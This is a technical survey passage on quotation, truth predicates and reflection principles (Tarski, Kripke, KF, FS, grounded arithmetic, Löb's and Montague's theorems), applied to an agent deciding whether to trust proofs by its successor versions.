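Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) need the distinction in *Understanding Trust* for agents that use probabilities. They write π\*(o) for the action the agent actually takes after observation o, and E(u | …) for the utility it expects if the condition after the bar holds. Seen from outside the agent, the condition π\*(o) = a is already true or false, so it is either a tautology or a contradiction. They therefore treat π\* inside an expectation as a symbol in the agent's own language, so the condition means "I do a". An agent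 that doesn't yet know what it will do can consider this condition without contradiction.

They write corners around a when its value should be filled in from outside, and compare this to a Python string in which {username} becomes "Alice". Their corners thus do the work of Fallenstein and Soares's overbar, not that of the quotation ⌜φ⌝. One decision rule they study is

π\*(o) := argmaxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = ⌜a⌝),

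where argmaxₐ picks out the action a with the highest value. The agent supposes in turn that it does each available action and takes the one with the highest expected utility. The definition is circular, since π\* appears on both sides, but a quine resolves this by giving the program access to its own source.

The agent may also think about its own maximisation, and then there are two places from which a value could come. Demski and colleagues use lower corners for the second:

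E(u | π\*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π\*(o) = ⌞a⌟)).

Here the maximisation is part of the agent's thought, and ⌞a⌟ takes its values from that maximisation. The condition therefore means "I do whatever my maximisation returns", without specifying an action.

### A case in numbers

Suppose the agent expects 10 from action A and 4 from action B. Maximising will return A, but the agent has not yet worked this out and gives A and B a probability of ½ each.

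Quoting the result of the maximisation means computing it from outside and inserting the answer, so the condition becomes "I do A" and the expected utility is 10. If the maximisation stays unquoted, the condition is "I do whatever my maximisation returns", and the expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

Both conditions describe the same action, but the agent learns something new only from "I do A", because it was already certain that it does whatever its maximisation returns. Demski and colleagues state this certainty as an assumption and deliberately leave the maximisation unquoted. Quoting it would make the agent certain that it does A.

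An agent can have these two estimates without knowing which is larger, because its estimates are distinct from its beliefs about them. In an example this small it would soon find out, but when each estimate takes a long calculation, the agent may have to form an opinion about the result before it finishes.

If the agent assigns A probability p, the unquoted description is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p. With p = 0.9 this is 9.4, and it reaches 10 only when p = 1. So an agent with p = ½ would give up as much as 3 units of utility to have A fixed in advance. To prove that agents of this kind do not want to modify themselves, Demski and colleagues assume that the description is worth at least as much as the best particular action. They acknowledge this is a strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The assumption does not always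 require the agent to know its action. If A and B were both worth 10, the agent could be unsure which it would take and still expect 10.

### How quoting errors show up in a proof

The easiest error to detect is putting a sentence where its name belongs. Taken literally, □(0 = 0) applies a predicate of numbers to a sentence, so it is not a formula and a proof checker rejects it. An extra layer of quotation is harder to notice. The formula □⌜⌜0 = 0⌝⌝ is well formed, but it means that a numeral, rather than a sentence, has a proof. This is false, so a sound theory cannot prove it. A third error is to treat the step from □⌜φ⌝ to φ as only a change of notation. That step requires the reflection principle, which the theory may not have.

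Quoting a variable instead of its value changes what the agent has to prove. Suppose that on day 7 the button machine sets n to 8 but looks for a proof of the formula Done(n) instead of the sentence Done(8). In standard proof systems, a formula with a free variable is provable exactly when its generalisation is, so the machine needs a proof of ∀n Done(n), which means that there is always another press to come. It would therefore reject a valid proof that it will press the button on day 9. In a written proof, this error appears as a quantifier that binds no variable. Setting n to 8 in ∀n □⌜Done(n)⌝ leaves □⌜Done(n)⌝, because the quoted n does not change.

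Even with the overbars, a proof can go wrong by moving a quantifier into the quotation, from ∀n □⌜φ(n̄)⌝ to □⌜∀n φ(n)⌝. The first formula allows a different proof for each number, while the second requires a single proof that covers all numbers. In Robinson arithmetic, this step fails when φ(n) is n ≠ Sn, as the Caesar example shows.

Replacing a term inside a quotation with an equal one leaves a different gap, because T may not prove that the two terms are equal. Suppose T proves that action 1 is at least as good as the default, and the machine's program returns 1. It does not immediately follow that T proves "the action my program returns is at least as good as the default". The missing premise is that T proves the program returns 1. If the program's run ends, T can prove this from a record of the run. Without that premise, the proof uses a fact that is true but not available inside T.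 With probabilities, the same error raises the agent's estimate from 7 to 10 even though the agent has learned nothing.

A language that can also turn names back into expressions allows further errors. Farmer writes ⟦e⟧ for the value of the expression that e names, so ⟦⌜x + 3⌝⟧ is x + 3. Let c be a constant whose value is ⌜x + 3⌝. The text of ⟦c⟧ does not contain x, but its value depends on x. Replacing x with 5 throughout the text therefore changes nothing, although the value should become 8. A rule that applies only "if x does not occur in the formula" can thus lead to a false conclusion even when x does not appear in the text. In Farmer's system, such conditions have to be proved and cannot just be checked by inspecting the text. The system also restricts quotation to expressions that do not contain ⟦ ⟧. With this restriction, ⟦⌜A⌝⟧ = A holds for every A that the language can quote. Without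 some such restriction, the liar sentence could be constructed again, because evaluating the name of a sentence amounts to applying a truth predicate to it.

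## Adding a truth predicate

The button machine's language can name sentences and describe which of them have proofs, but it can't yet call a sentence true. For a single known sentence this makes no difference, because the machine can assert Done(8) instead of "Done(8) is true". It matters for sentences that the machine cannot list, such as the theorems that tomorrow's version will find. To trust tomorrow's version is to accept the reflection principle for its theory, an infinite list with one conditional for each sentence. Variables in the language stand for numbers, not for sentences, so the machine cannot put "for all φ" in front of this list. With a predicate T for truth, it can express the whole list as one sentence about codes:

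∀x (□x → T(x)).

To use this general statement, the machine also needs the T-sentences, the equivalences T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ. If tomorrow's version proves Done(9), the general statement gives T⌜Done(9)⌝, and the T-sentence for Done(9) then gives Done(9). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) treats "everything provable in S is true" as the fullest way to express that a theory S is sound.

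### The liar and Tarski's theorem

Suppose a theory S contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and proves T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for every sentence φ of its own language, including sentences that contain T.

1. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula ¬T(x), gives a sentence L with S ⊢ L ↔ ¬T⌜L⌝. This is the liar sentence.
2. The T-sentence for L gives S ⊢ L ↔ T⌜L⌝.
3. So S ⊢ T⌜L⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜L⌝, which is a contradiction.

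A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove all its own T-sentences. This holds whether T is a formula of arithmetic or a new symbol with the T-sentences as axioms. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, take S to be the set of all true sentences of arithmetic and obtain Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences. The provability predicate does pick out the codes of the provable sentences, so truth and provability differ for every theory that has such a predicate. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) applies the theorem to probabilities that arithmetic can define.

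*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) points out that this argument does not rule out defining truth for a restricted language, defining truth in a stronger language, or using a predicate that satisfies only some of the T-sentences.

A restricted truth predicate covers some of the sentences the button machine needs. If each day's proof search has a time limit, a computer can work out whether Press(n) holds for any n, and Done(n) only adds one "there is" quantifier in front. Arithmetic can define truth for all sentences of this form. The liar paradox does not arise, because the negation of this truth predicate is a "for all" statement, which the predicate does not cover. But "after every day there is a later press" has another quantifier, so it needs a more complex predicate. Arithmetic has a truth predicate for each limit on the nesting of quantifiers, but no single formula that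 defines truth for all arithmetic sentences.

### Tarski's hierarchy of languages

Tarski solved this problem by defining truth for one language in a richer language. Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic. L₁ adds a predicate T₁ that applies only to sentences of L₀, L₂ adds a predicate T₂ that applies only to sentences of L₁, and so on. Each predicate satisfies all the T-sentences for the language below it.

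The diagonal lemma still gives a sentence λ equivalent to ¬T₁⌜λ⌝. But λ contains T₁, so it is not in L₀ and has no T-sentence for T₁. Since T₁ applies only to sentences of L₀, ¬T₁⌜λ⌝ holds. So λ is true, and L₂ can express this as T₂⌜λ⌝.

The logic stays classical, but no level can express "everything provable at this level is true". A machine whose language is L₅ can endorse a successor whose language is L₄, which can endorse one whose language is L₃. After five handovers, the successor's language has no truth predicate, but the button machine faces an endless series of days. Adding levels indexed by infinite ordinals does not solve this, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

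Albert Visser studied a hierarchy that runs in the other direction, in which Tₙ covers sentences whose truth predicates all have numbers greater than n. If n is the day, each version can call the statements of all later versions true. Any finite set of these T-sentences uses only finitely many predicates, which form an ordinary hierarchy when numbered in reverse, so the whole theory is consistent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has no model in which the numbers are just 0, 1, 2, …. The theory in which a press happens on some day, but not on any particular day, has the same defect.

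### Compositional truth over arithmetic

An embedded agent cannot turn to a richer language outside its own. In 3:AM's *on the nature of truth*, the philosopher Volker Halbach gives a similar reason for preferring axioms to definitions: axioms can describe truth for the whole of one's language "without the need of ascending to a stronger metalanguage". The axiomatic approach adds T to Peano arithmetic (PA) as a new symbol, along with axioms for how it behaves.

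The simplest axioms are the T-sentences for all sentences of arithmetic. They are conservative over PA: adding them to PA proves no new sentences that don't contain T. Tarski considered them too weak. For each particular φ, they prove that either φ or ¬φ is true, but they do not prove that this holds for every sentence, because the general law covers infinitely many cases and any one proof uses only finitely many T-sentences.

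Compositional axioms supply such laws directly. For all sentences A and B of arithmetic:

- an equation between two numerals is true exactly if they are the same numeral;
- ¬A is true exactly if A is not true;
- A ∧ B is true exactly if both parts are true, and A ∨ B exactly if at least one part is;
- ∀v A(v) is true exactly if A(n̄) is true for every number n, and ∃v A(v) exactly if A(n̄) is true for some n.

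Whether these axioms prove new theorems of arithmetic depends on induction. The natural proof that all theorems of PA are true goes through an arbitrary PA proof line by line. The axioms are true, and each rule leads from true sentences to true sentences, so every line is true. This argument uses induction on the formula "line n is true", which contains T. If the induction axioms cover only formulas without T, the argument fails, and the theory, known as CT⁻, is conservative over PA. With induction for formulas containing T, the theory, called CT, proves ∀x (□x → T(x)), where □ stands for provability in PA. CT also proves that 0 = 1 is not true, so it proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do.

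CT⁻ needs very little additional induction to prove that all of PA's theorems are true. Over CT⁻, that statement is equivalent to induction for formulas whose quantifiers all have an upper bound. A 1986 proof by Henryk Kotlarski was long thought to establish this, until Heck and Visser found a gap in it around 2012. Mateusz Łełyk published a proof of the missing direction in 2023. An apparently trivial principle has the same strength: if a disjunction of any finite length is true, then one of its parts is true. Without this principle, CT⁻ has models in which "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …" is true for some non-standard number of repetitions.

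A truth predicate can be useful to an agent even when it doesn't help prove anything new about numbers. CT⁻ remains conservative over PA when we add the axiom that every instance of PA's induction is true, but some theorems of PA have vastly shorter proofs in the new theory than in PA. This could matter to a machine with limited time to search for proofs.

Suppose that on day 7 the machine reasons in CT and knows that its next version will reason in PA. On day 8 that version will either press or have a PA proof of Done(9). CT proves that PA's theorems are true, so Done(8) follows in both cases and the machine may wait. This argument does not let it approve a successor that reasons in CT, because some of that successor's theorems contain T and CT's truth axioms cover only sentences without T.

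### Letting truth apply to itself

To cover such a successor, T has to apply to sentences that contain T. One might add the T-sentences for all of these and leave out only the ones that cause a contradiction, but Vann McGee showed in 1992 that this does not work. Take any arithmetical sentence A that PA neither proves nor refutes. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C with

C ↔ (T⌜C⌝ ↔ A).

Suppose we add the T-sentence T⌜C⌝ ↔ C to PA, where C is equivalent to (T⌜C⌝ ↔ A). If C and T⌜C⌝ both hold, then T⌜C⌝ ↔ A holds, and so does A. If neither holds, then T⌜C⌝ ↔ A fails, and since T⌜C⌝ is false, A must be true. So PA with this T-sentence proves A. If A is "PA is inconsistent", then adding a T-sentence that is consistent with PA lets us prove a falsehood about numbers. There are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of T-sentences, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer a true one.

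A safer choice is to keep the T-sentences only for those φ in which every T occurs under an even number of negations. This excludes the liar, and the resulting theory proves no false arithmetical statement. But like the T-sentences for arithmetic alone, it cannot prove some of the general laws.

### Kripke's construction

In 1975 Saul Kripke described a way to build up truth in stages. At stage 0 no sentence has a truth value. Each later stage evaluates every sentence using the values from the previous stage. T⌜φ⌝ is true if φ was already true, false if φ was already false, and otherwise has no value. ¬φ has the opposite value to φ, or no value if φ has none. A conjunction is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, even if the other has no value, and otherwise has no value. A disjunction is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise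 has no value. "For all" works like a conjunction of all its instances. These rules for connectives and quantifiers are called the strong Kleene scheme.

| Sentence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | true | true | true | true |
| "0 = 0" is true | none | true | true | true |
| Liar: this sentence is not true | none | none | none | none |
| Truth-teller: this sentence is true | none | none | none | none |

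Once a sentence has a value it keeps it, because these rules never assign a value on the grounds that some sentence lacks one. The process continues past all the finite stages. In the sequence "0 = 0", "'0 = 0' is true", "''0 = 0' is true' is true" and so on, each sentence gets its value one stage after the previous one, so "all of these are true" gets its value only after infinitely many stages. Eventually a stage adds nothing new. This stage is the least fixed point, and the sentences that have a value there are called grounded. *Groundedness* (Kriener, 2014) treats this construction and the well-founded sets of ordinary set theory as cases of one general notion.

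The liar and the truth-teller both lack a value in the least fixed point, but for different reasons. If the process starts with the truth-teller already true, or already false, it reaches a different fixed point that keeps that value. The liar can't keep either value, because each would force the opposite one. Taking the least fixed point avoids arbitrary choices like the one for the truth-teller.

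At a fixed point, φ and T⌜φ⌝ have the same truth value or both lack one, so an agent could infer either from the other. But the general statements that motivated the truth predicate often have no truth value. Suppose a successor uses classical logic and proves L ∨ ¬L. Neither L nor ¬L has a value, so the disjunction has none either. "Everything the successor proves is true" is then false if the successor also proves something false, and otherwise has no value.

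The same happens to an agent's endorsement of its own theory. Let E be "everything this theory proves is true", and suppose the theory proves E. Then E covers itself, so it can become true only if it was true at an earlier stage. If all the other theorems are true, E, like the truth-teller, never gets a value.

The language also cannot express everything the construction shows. Someone who follows the stages from outside can see that the liar sentence never becomes true, but in the language itself, "the liar is not true" is equivalent to the liar, so it has no truth value.

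### The Kripke–Feferman axioms

Kripke's construction takes place in set theory, outside the language that contains T. Solomon Feferman turned it into axioms that an agent could reason with. The theory KF has the laws of arithmetic, with induction for formulas containing T, and gives separate conditions for the truth of a sentence and the truth of its negation. For example, ¬(A ∧ B) is true exactly if ¬A or ¬B is true. Two further axioms let T apply to itself:

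- T⌜T⌜φ⌝⌝ ↔ T⌜φ⌝;
- T⌜¬T⌜φ⌝⌝ ↔ T⌜¬φ⌝.

In KF, these are laws for all sentences. KF omits the law that ¬A is true exactly if A is not true, because that law would assign the liar sentence a truth value.

Since L amounts to ¬T⌜L⌝, the second axiom gives T⌜L⌝ ↔ T⌜¬L⌝, so either both the liar and its negation are true or neither is. Kripke's construction excludes the first case, and some versions of KF add an axiom that does the same. These versions prove ¬T⌜L⌝, which is equivalent to L, so they also prove L. An agent that used such a theory would assert the liar and also assert that it is not true.

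This happens because KF applies classical logic to a non-classical notion of truth. Adding the rule "if φ is a theorem, so is T⌜φ⌝" would make KF inconsistent. The version with the extra axiom also proves that one of its own theorems, L, is not true, whereas an agent wants to affirm that its theorems are true.

In return, KF recovers Tarski's hierarchy through all levels below ε₀, the limit of the infinite ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), …, so it can prove the soundness of many weaker theories with typed truth predicates. Halbach and Leon Horsten proposed a variant, PKF, whose own proofs also use Kripke's logic. PKF no longer proves sentences that it also proves to be untrue, but it proves considerably less than KF, even about numbers.

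Andrea Cantini's theory VF keeps classical logic under T in another way, by counting every classical tautology as true, including L ∨ ¬L. "Or" is then no longer compositional, because L ∨ ¬L is true although neither L nor ¬L is.

### The Friedman–Sheard axioms

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory FS (1987) makes the opposite choice to KF. It extends all the compositional laws to sentences containing T, including the law for negation. It then has to give up T⌜T⌜φ⌝⌝ ↔ T⌜φ⌝, because for the liar the two together give

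T⌜L⌝ ↔ T⌜¬T⌜L⌝⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜T⌜L⌝⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜L⌝.

In its place, FS has two rules. From a proof of φ one may infer T⌜φ⌝, and from a proof of T⌜φ⌝ one may infer φ. The rules apply only to theorems, so one cannot use them to infer that L is true from the assumption that L holds. FS proves that either L or ¬L is true, but does not prove which.

The resulting theory is classical throughout, and FS proves a sentence exactly if it proves that the sentence is true. But a 1985 result by McGee shows that FS is ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some formula φ(x) it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and also proves that φ(n) fails for some n. The argument uses a relative of the liar sentence. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence M equivalent to "for some n, Mₙ is not true", where M₀ is M and Mₙ₊₁ is the sentence "Mₙ is true".

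1. Suppose M fails. Then every Mₙ is true, and in particular M is true.
2. Every Mₙ₊₁ is also true, so "Mₙ is true" is true for every n. By the law for "for all", the sentence "every Mₙ is true" is itself true. This sentence is equivalent to ¬M, so ¬M is true, and by the law for negation M is not true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 contradict each other. So FS proves M, which means that some Mₙ is not true.
4. Since FS proves M, its first rule gives "M₀ is true". Applying the rule again gives "M₁ is true", and so on for every particular number.

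FS is consistent, because no single proof covers all the cases in step 4. But no interpretation of T over the ordinary numbers makes all its theorems true. FS also proves that every Mₙ is a theorem of FS. Together with step 3, this means that FS proves that some of its own theorems are not true, as KF does with the extra axiom. Adding "everything FS proves is true" to FS would therefore make it inconsistent.

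The problem affects only sentences about truth, since all the arithmetical theorems of FS are correct. So if the machine is described in arithmetic and FS proves Done(8), a press will occur. FS recovers every finite level of Tarski's hierarchy but no infinite ones, so it is much weaker than KF.

### Revising a guess about truth

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory keeps classical logic by giving up the idea that truth has a fixed extension. It starts from any guess about which sentences T applies to. The sentences that come out true when evaluated classically under this guess form the next guess.

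Suppose the first guess is that T applies to nothing. Then 0 = 0 is true at every step, while "'0 = 0' is true" is false at the first step and true from then on. The liar comes out true, then false, and keeps alternating. The truth-teller is false at every step, but it would always have been true if the first guess had included it. The theory thus separates sentences that settle on the same value whatever the starting guess, sentences whose final value depends on the guess, and sentences that never settle.

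The process also continues through infinite stages, where it is not obvious how to treat sentences that have not settled. Hans Herzberger, who developed a similar theory, counts them as untrue at such a stage, Gupta returns them to their value in the first guess, and Belnap allows any choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes FS as axiomatising all the finite stages of this process. This is consistent with FS being ω-inconsistent, because each further revision makes more uses of FS's first rule valid, but no guess makes them all valid at once. An agent could use classical logic and all the compositional laws at any stage, but it would have no final stage at which to say which sentences are true. The definition of the process again uses set theory outside the language.

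### Truth as a computation that ends

*Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) presents the liar as forcing a choice between consistency, excluded middle (the law that φ ∨ ¬φ always holds) and a truth predicate. Giving up excluded middle is not enough on its own, because the full set of T-sentences is also inconsistent in intuitionistic logic, which lacks that law. *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) therefore uses intuitionistic logic and restricts the T-sentences to meaningful sentences. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) adds a predicate for assertibility.

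Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at EPFL, instead changes the rules of proof. He reads Kripke's grounded sentences as computations that end with 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and the ungrounded ones as computations that never end. *Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenković, 2025) uses this idea to build grounded arithmetic, which accepts any recursive definition, including L ≡ ¬L.

In classical logic this definition leads to a contradiction. Assuming L gives ¬L, which proves ¬L by contradiction, and ¬L then gives L. Grounded arithmetic allows a proof by contradiction about p only after a proof of p ∨ ¬p, that is, a proof that p has a value. For the liar, the only way to prove L ∨ ¬L would be to complete the proof by contradiction first, so this derivation is blocked. The rule for proving "if p, then q" has the same precondition, which blocks Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true,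 then pigs fly". Curry's paradox does not need excluded middle, so it also arises in intuitionistic logic.

In *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, Srikanth and Ford (2026) used a proof assistant to check that the liar, the truth-teller and Curry's sentence never reach a value. If the liar reached a value in some number of steps, the sentence it negates, which is the liar itself, would have to reach one in fewer steps. Repeating the argument leads to a computation of zero steps, which yields no value.

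The version with quantifiers is reflective grounded arithmetic, or RGA. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) explains how RGA makes "for all" computable. A universal statement is true if the system's own proof search finds a single proof that works for every number, and false if the search refutes the statement for some particular number. A computer can therefore list the grounded truths of RGA one after another. It cannot do this for the truths of classical arithmetic, so the obstacle in Tarski's theorem does not arise in the same form for RGA.

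In August 2026, Ford's *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* defined a truth predicate for the full language of RGA, quantifiers included, as a term of RGA itself. The term comes from a program that checks how RGA's sentences evaluate. The Isabelle/HOL development proves that the predicate matches grounded truth in both directions, and then establishes four results:

- if RGA proves a formula, it also proves that the formula is true;
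- RGA can prove internally that any grounded truth is provable;
- internal truth implies internal provability;
- RGA is consistent.

To reach this result, Ford also wrote a proof-checker for RGA in RGA's own language and verified it. An embedded agent would need something close to this to examine its own reasoning. However, the first result, like the first rule of FS, applies to each theorem separately, so it is weaker than a proof in RGA of the single sentence "everything RGA proves is true". Ford also proves the results about RGA in Isabelle's higher-order logic, which is classical and far stronger than arithmetic, so the assurance that RGA is consistent still comes from outside RGA.

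The drawback of RGA is its weaker logic. For quantified sentences φ, RGA does not always prove φ ∨ ¬φ. Deriving ψ from an assumption φ establishes "if φ, then ψ" only when φ has a truth value. Some generalisations about numbers have no truth value in RGA even though each of their instances has a proof. FS, by contrast, can prove that such a generalisation is false.

For the button machine, the most serious loss concerns endless searches. Done(9) is a search through the days for a press. If a press comes, RGA can find it and prove Done(9). If no press comes, RGA may be unable to prove that, and then it cannot prove that either a press comes or none does. A classical machine can use that disjunction freely when it compares two plans. *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) restores much of this reasoning by adding the rule that a universal statement has a definite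 answer if every instance of it does. The extended system can certify that a question has an answer even when it cannot find the answer, and it classifies its own Gödel sentence as such a question.

The logic also takes more work to use, because an ordinary definition such as "n is even" needs a proof that it always yields a value before the usual rules apply. Kehrli (2025) automated many of these proofs in Isabelle. The system cannot directly state that the liar sentence L has no value, because "not true" in grounded arithmetic means "false". Ford has suggested expressing the lack of a value as the absence of a proof of either L or ¬L, but presents the idea as work in progress.

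### Comparing the options

The table compares the options by whether they keep classical logic, whether truth applies to sentences that contain the truth predicate, and which general statements they support. The entry for Tarski's hierarchy assumes compositional axioms and full induction at each level.

| Option | Classical logic | Self-application | General statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski's hierarchy | yes | to lower levels only | each level proves that the theorems of the level below are true |
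| CT | yes | no | all theorems of PA are true |
| Kripke's least fixed point | no | yes | no value if a single ungrounded case leaves the matter open |
| KF | for its own reasoning, but not under T | yes | compositional laws without the one for negation; hierarchy up to ε₀ |
| FS | yes | yes, with rules in place of T⌜T⌜φ⌝⌝ ↔ T⌜φ⌝ | all compositional laws; finite levels of the hierarchy |
| Revision theory | yes, at each stage | yes, but some values never settle | all compositional laws after each revision |
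| RGA | no | yes | true only if one proof works for an arbitrary number |

An agent that hands over to a weaker successor can use CT and avoid the complications of self-application. If the successor reasons in the same theory as the agent, none of the classical theories is enough, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

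## Stating that what is believed or proved is true

An agent without a suitable truth predicate can still state its trust in a theory S, by accepting a separate conditional for each sentence. Suppose S contains PA, and let □ stand for provability in S. The reflection principle for a single sentence φ is

□φ → φ.

The general form allows φ to contain a variable:

∀n (□⌜φ(n̄)⌝ → φ(n)).

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) uses this form, with any number of variables, to express the soundness of S. The button machine needs it because there are infinitely many days. With separate conditionals for Done(8), Done(9) and so on, the machine could trust a proof about any particular day, but it could not conclude that such proofs can be trusted for every day.

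The instance for φ = "0 = 1" is equivalent to the consistency of S, which a consistent S cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem. Löb's theorem rules out giving up only this instance and keeping the useful ones, such as the instance for Done(9).

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. In his answer, Martin Löb proved more generally that if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

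The proof uses a sentence ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof in S, then φ". This is Curry's sentence with "has a proof" in place of "is true". Besides the diagonal lemma, which supplies ψ, the proof needs three facts about provability:

- Necessitation: if S proves χ, then S proves □χ.
- Distribution: S proves □(χ → θ) → (□χ → □θ).
- Introspection: S proves □χ → □□χ.

Now assume that S proves □φ → φ. S then proves each of these lines:

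1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by introspection.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □ψ, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption of trust only at line 7. The converse of the theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if X, then φ" for any statement X. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. If the hypothesis were false, a proof of "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" would lead to a proof of a falsehood, even though such a statement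 seems safe to make about any open problem.

### The knower paradox

None of the ten lines depends on what □ means, so the same reasoning applies to any predicate that obeys the three conditions. Let K(x) mean "the agent knows the sentence with code x". Most philosophers hold that only truths can be known, which gives K⌜φ⌝ → φ for every φ.

In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague derived a contradiction from this principle and some modest additional assumptions. They used a sentence D that means "the agent knows the negation of this sentence", so that D ↔ K⌜¬D⌝.

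1. Suppose D holds. Then the agent knows ¬D, and since whatever it knows is true, ¬D holds. So D refutes itself, and ¬D follows.
2. Step 1 relied only on arithmetic, logic and the conditional K⌜¬D⌝ → ¬D. If the agent knows this conditional, and also knows what follows from it, then it knows ¬D.
3. "The agent knows ¬D" is equivalent to D, so D holds after all.

The argument came out of work on another puzzle, the surprise test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* still treats the two as related. A teacher announces that there will be a test next week, on a day the students cannot know in advance. The students rule out the last day, then the day before it, and so on until no day is left, and are then surprised by the test. On one reading, the announcement is related to D because it refers to what the students can know from the announcement itself. Chow's *The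 Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* also describes links to Gödel's theorems and to game theory.

Montague's theorem of 1963 reduces the premises to two: K⌜φ⌝ → φ for every φ, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let G be the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence", so that G ↔ ¬K⌜G⌝. If the agent knew G, then G would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know G, which is what G means. This proves G, so by the rule the agent knows G, which is a contradiction. Unlike Löb's proof, this argument needs neither distribution nor introspection. It also works if K means "it is necessary that".

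In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that a version of Montague's argument applies to belief, without assuming that beliefs are true. Suppose an ideal believer accepts basic arithmetic, believes whatever follows logically from its beliefs, and believes that it has each belief it has. Suppose also that it trusts itself, meaning that for every sentence φ it believes "if I believe φ, then φ". Let G be the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". Following Montague's argument, the believer concludes that it does not believe G, and therefore that G is true. Since it now believes G, it also believes that it believes G. Its beliefs contradict each other, so by logic it believes every sentence.

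A predicate can safely be truthful as long as the agent's theory does not have to prove that it is. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, consider any predicate K that contains only true sentences and whose members a computer can list. For such a K, the sentence G is true but not in K. They show that K can contain all the truths of a given class exactly when a computer can list those truths. K can therefore contain every true sentence of the form "some number passes a finite check", which includes Done(9) if it is true and each day's proof search has a time limit. K cannot contain every true sentence of the form "every number passes a finite check", because G can take this form. Löb's theorem still applies to Done(9). Even if S's proofs about later presses are entirely reliable, S cannot prove "if S proves Done(9), then Done(9)" unless it proves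 Done(9).

### Ahrenbach's case against the standard logics

Logicians, economists and computer scientists usually model knowledge and belief with modal logic, where Kφ means "the agent knows that φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes that φ". Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the most widely used systems fail once the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge or belief. All three systems in the table also include distribution and necessitation.

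| Logic | Subject | Characteristic axioms |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | Kφ → φ; ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ |
| S4 | knowledge | Kφ → φ; Kφ → KKφ |
| KD45 | belief | ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ); Bφ → BBφ; ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ |

S4 has introspection as an axiom, and S5 can derive it. With a sentence like ψ, both therefore satisfy every condition of Löb's theorem. Both also have Kφ → φ as an axiom, so Löb's theorem gives Kφ for every φ, including contradictions.

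KD45 lacks the axiom that beliefs are true, but it requires them to be consistent, which is enough to cause the same failure. Consistency is written ¬B⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, and this is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. By necessitation, the agent believes this conditional. Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, so the agent believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach considers giving up Kφ → φ, but thinks that such a break with the philosophical tradition would need a defence of its own. He removes introspection instead. In both of his logics, knowledge implies truth and belief, and beliefs are consistent, but an agent need not know that it knows something or believe that it believes it. The two logics differ in what they demand of a belief:

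- Reasonable belief, Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ: an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
- Supported belief, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ: an agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

Supported belief is weaker than requiring the agent to believe that it knows whatever it believes. That stronger requirement would restore introspection, Bφ → BBφ. Ahrenbach proves that this formula does not follow in either logic and gives a small model in which Löb's theorem fails.

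These logics avoid Löb's theorem but not Montague's, whose only premises are Kφ → φ and necessitation for knowledge. Both logics keep these premises, so they are inconsistent if the agent can form a sentence G with G ↔ ¬KG, and Ahrenbach insists that a humanlike agent must be able to consider such sentences. By contrast, the axioms that concern only belief, distribution and consistency, hold together with necessitation for the truth predicate of the Friedman–Sheard theory FS, which is consistent even though arithmetic lets it form self-referring sentences.

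### Operators in place of predicates

A defender of S5 can reply that these sentences do not exist in its language. Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, distinguishes predicates, which turn names into sentences, from operators, which turn sentences into other sentences. In modal logic, K is an operator that attaches to φ directly, without quoting it, so the diagonal lemma does not apply to K. Grim reports the common view that the knower paradox shows knowledge and necessity must be operators.

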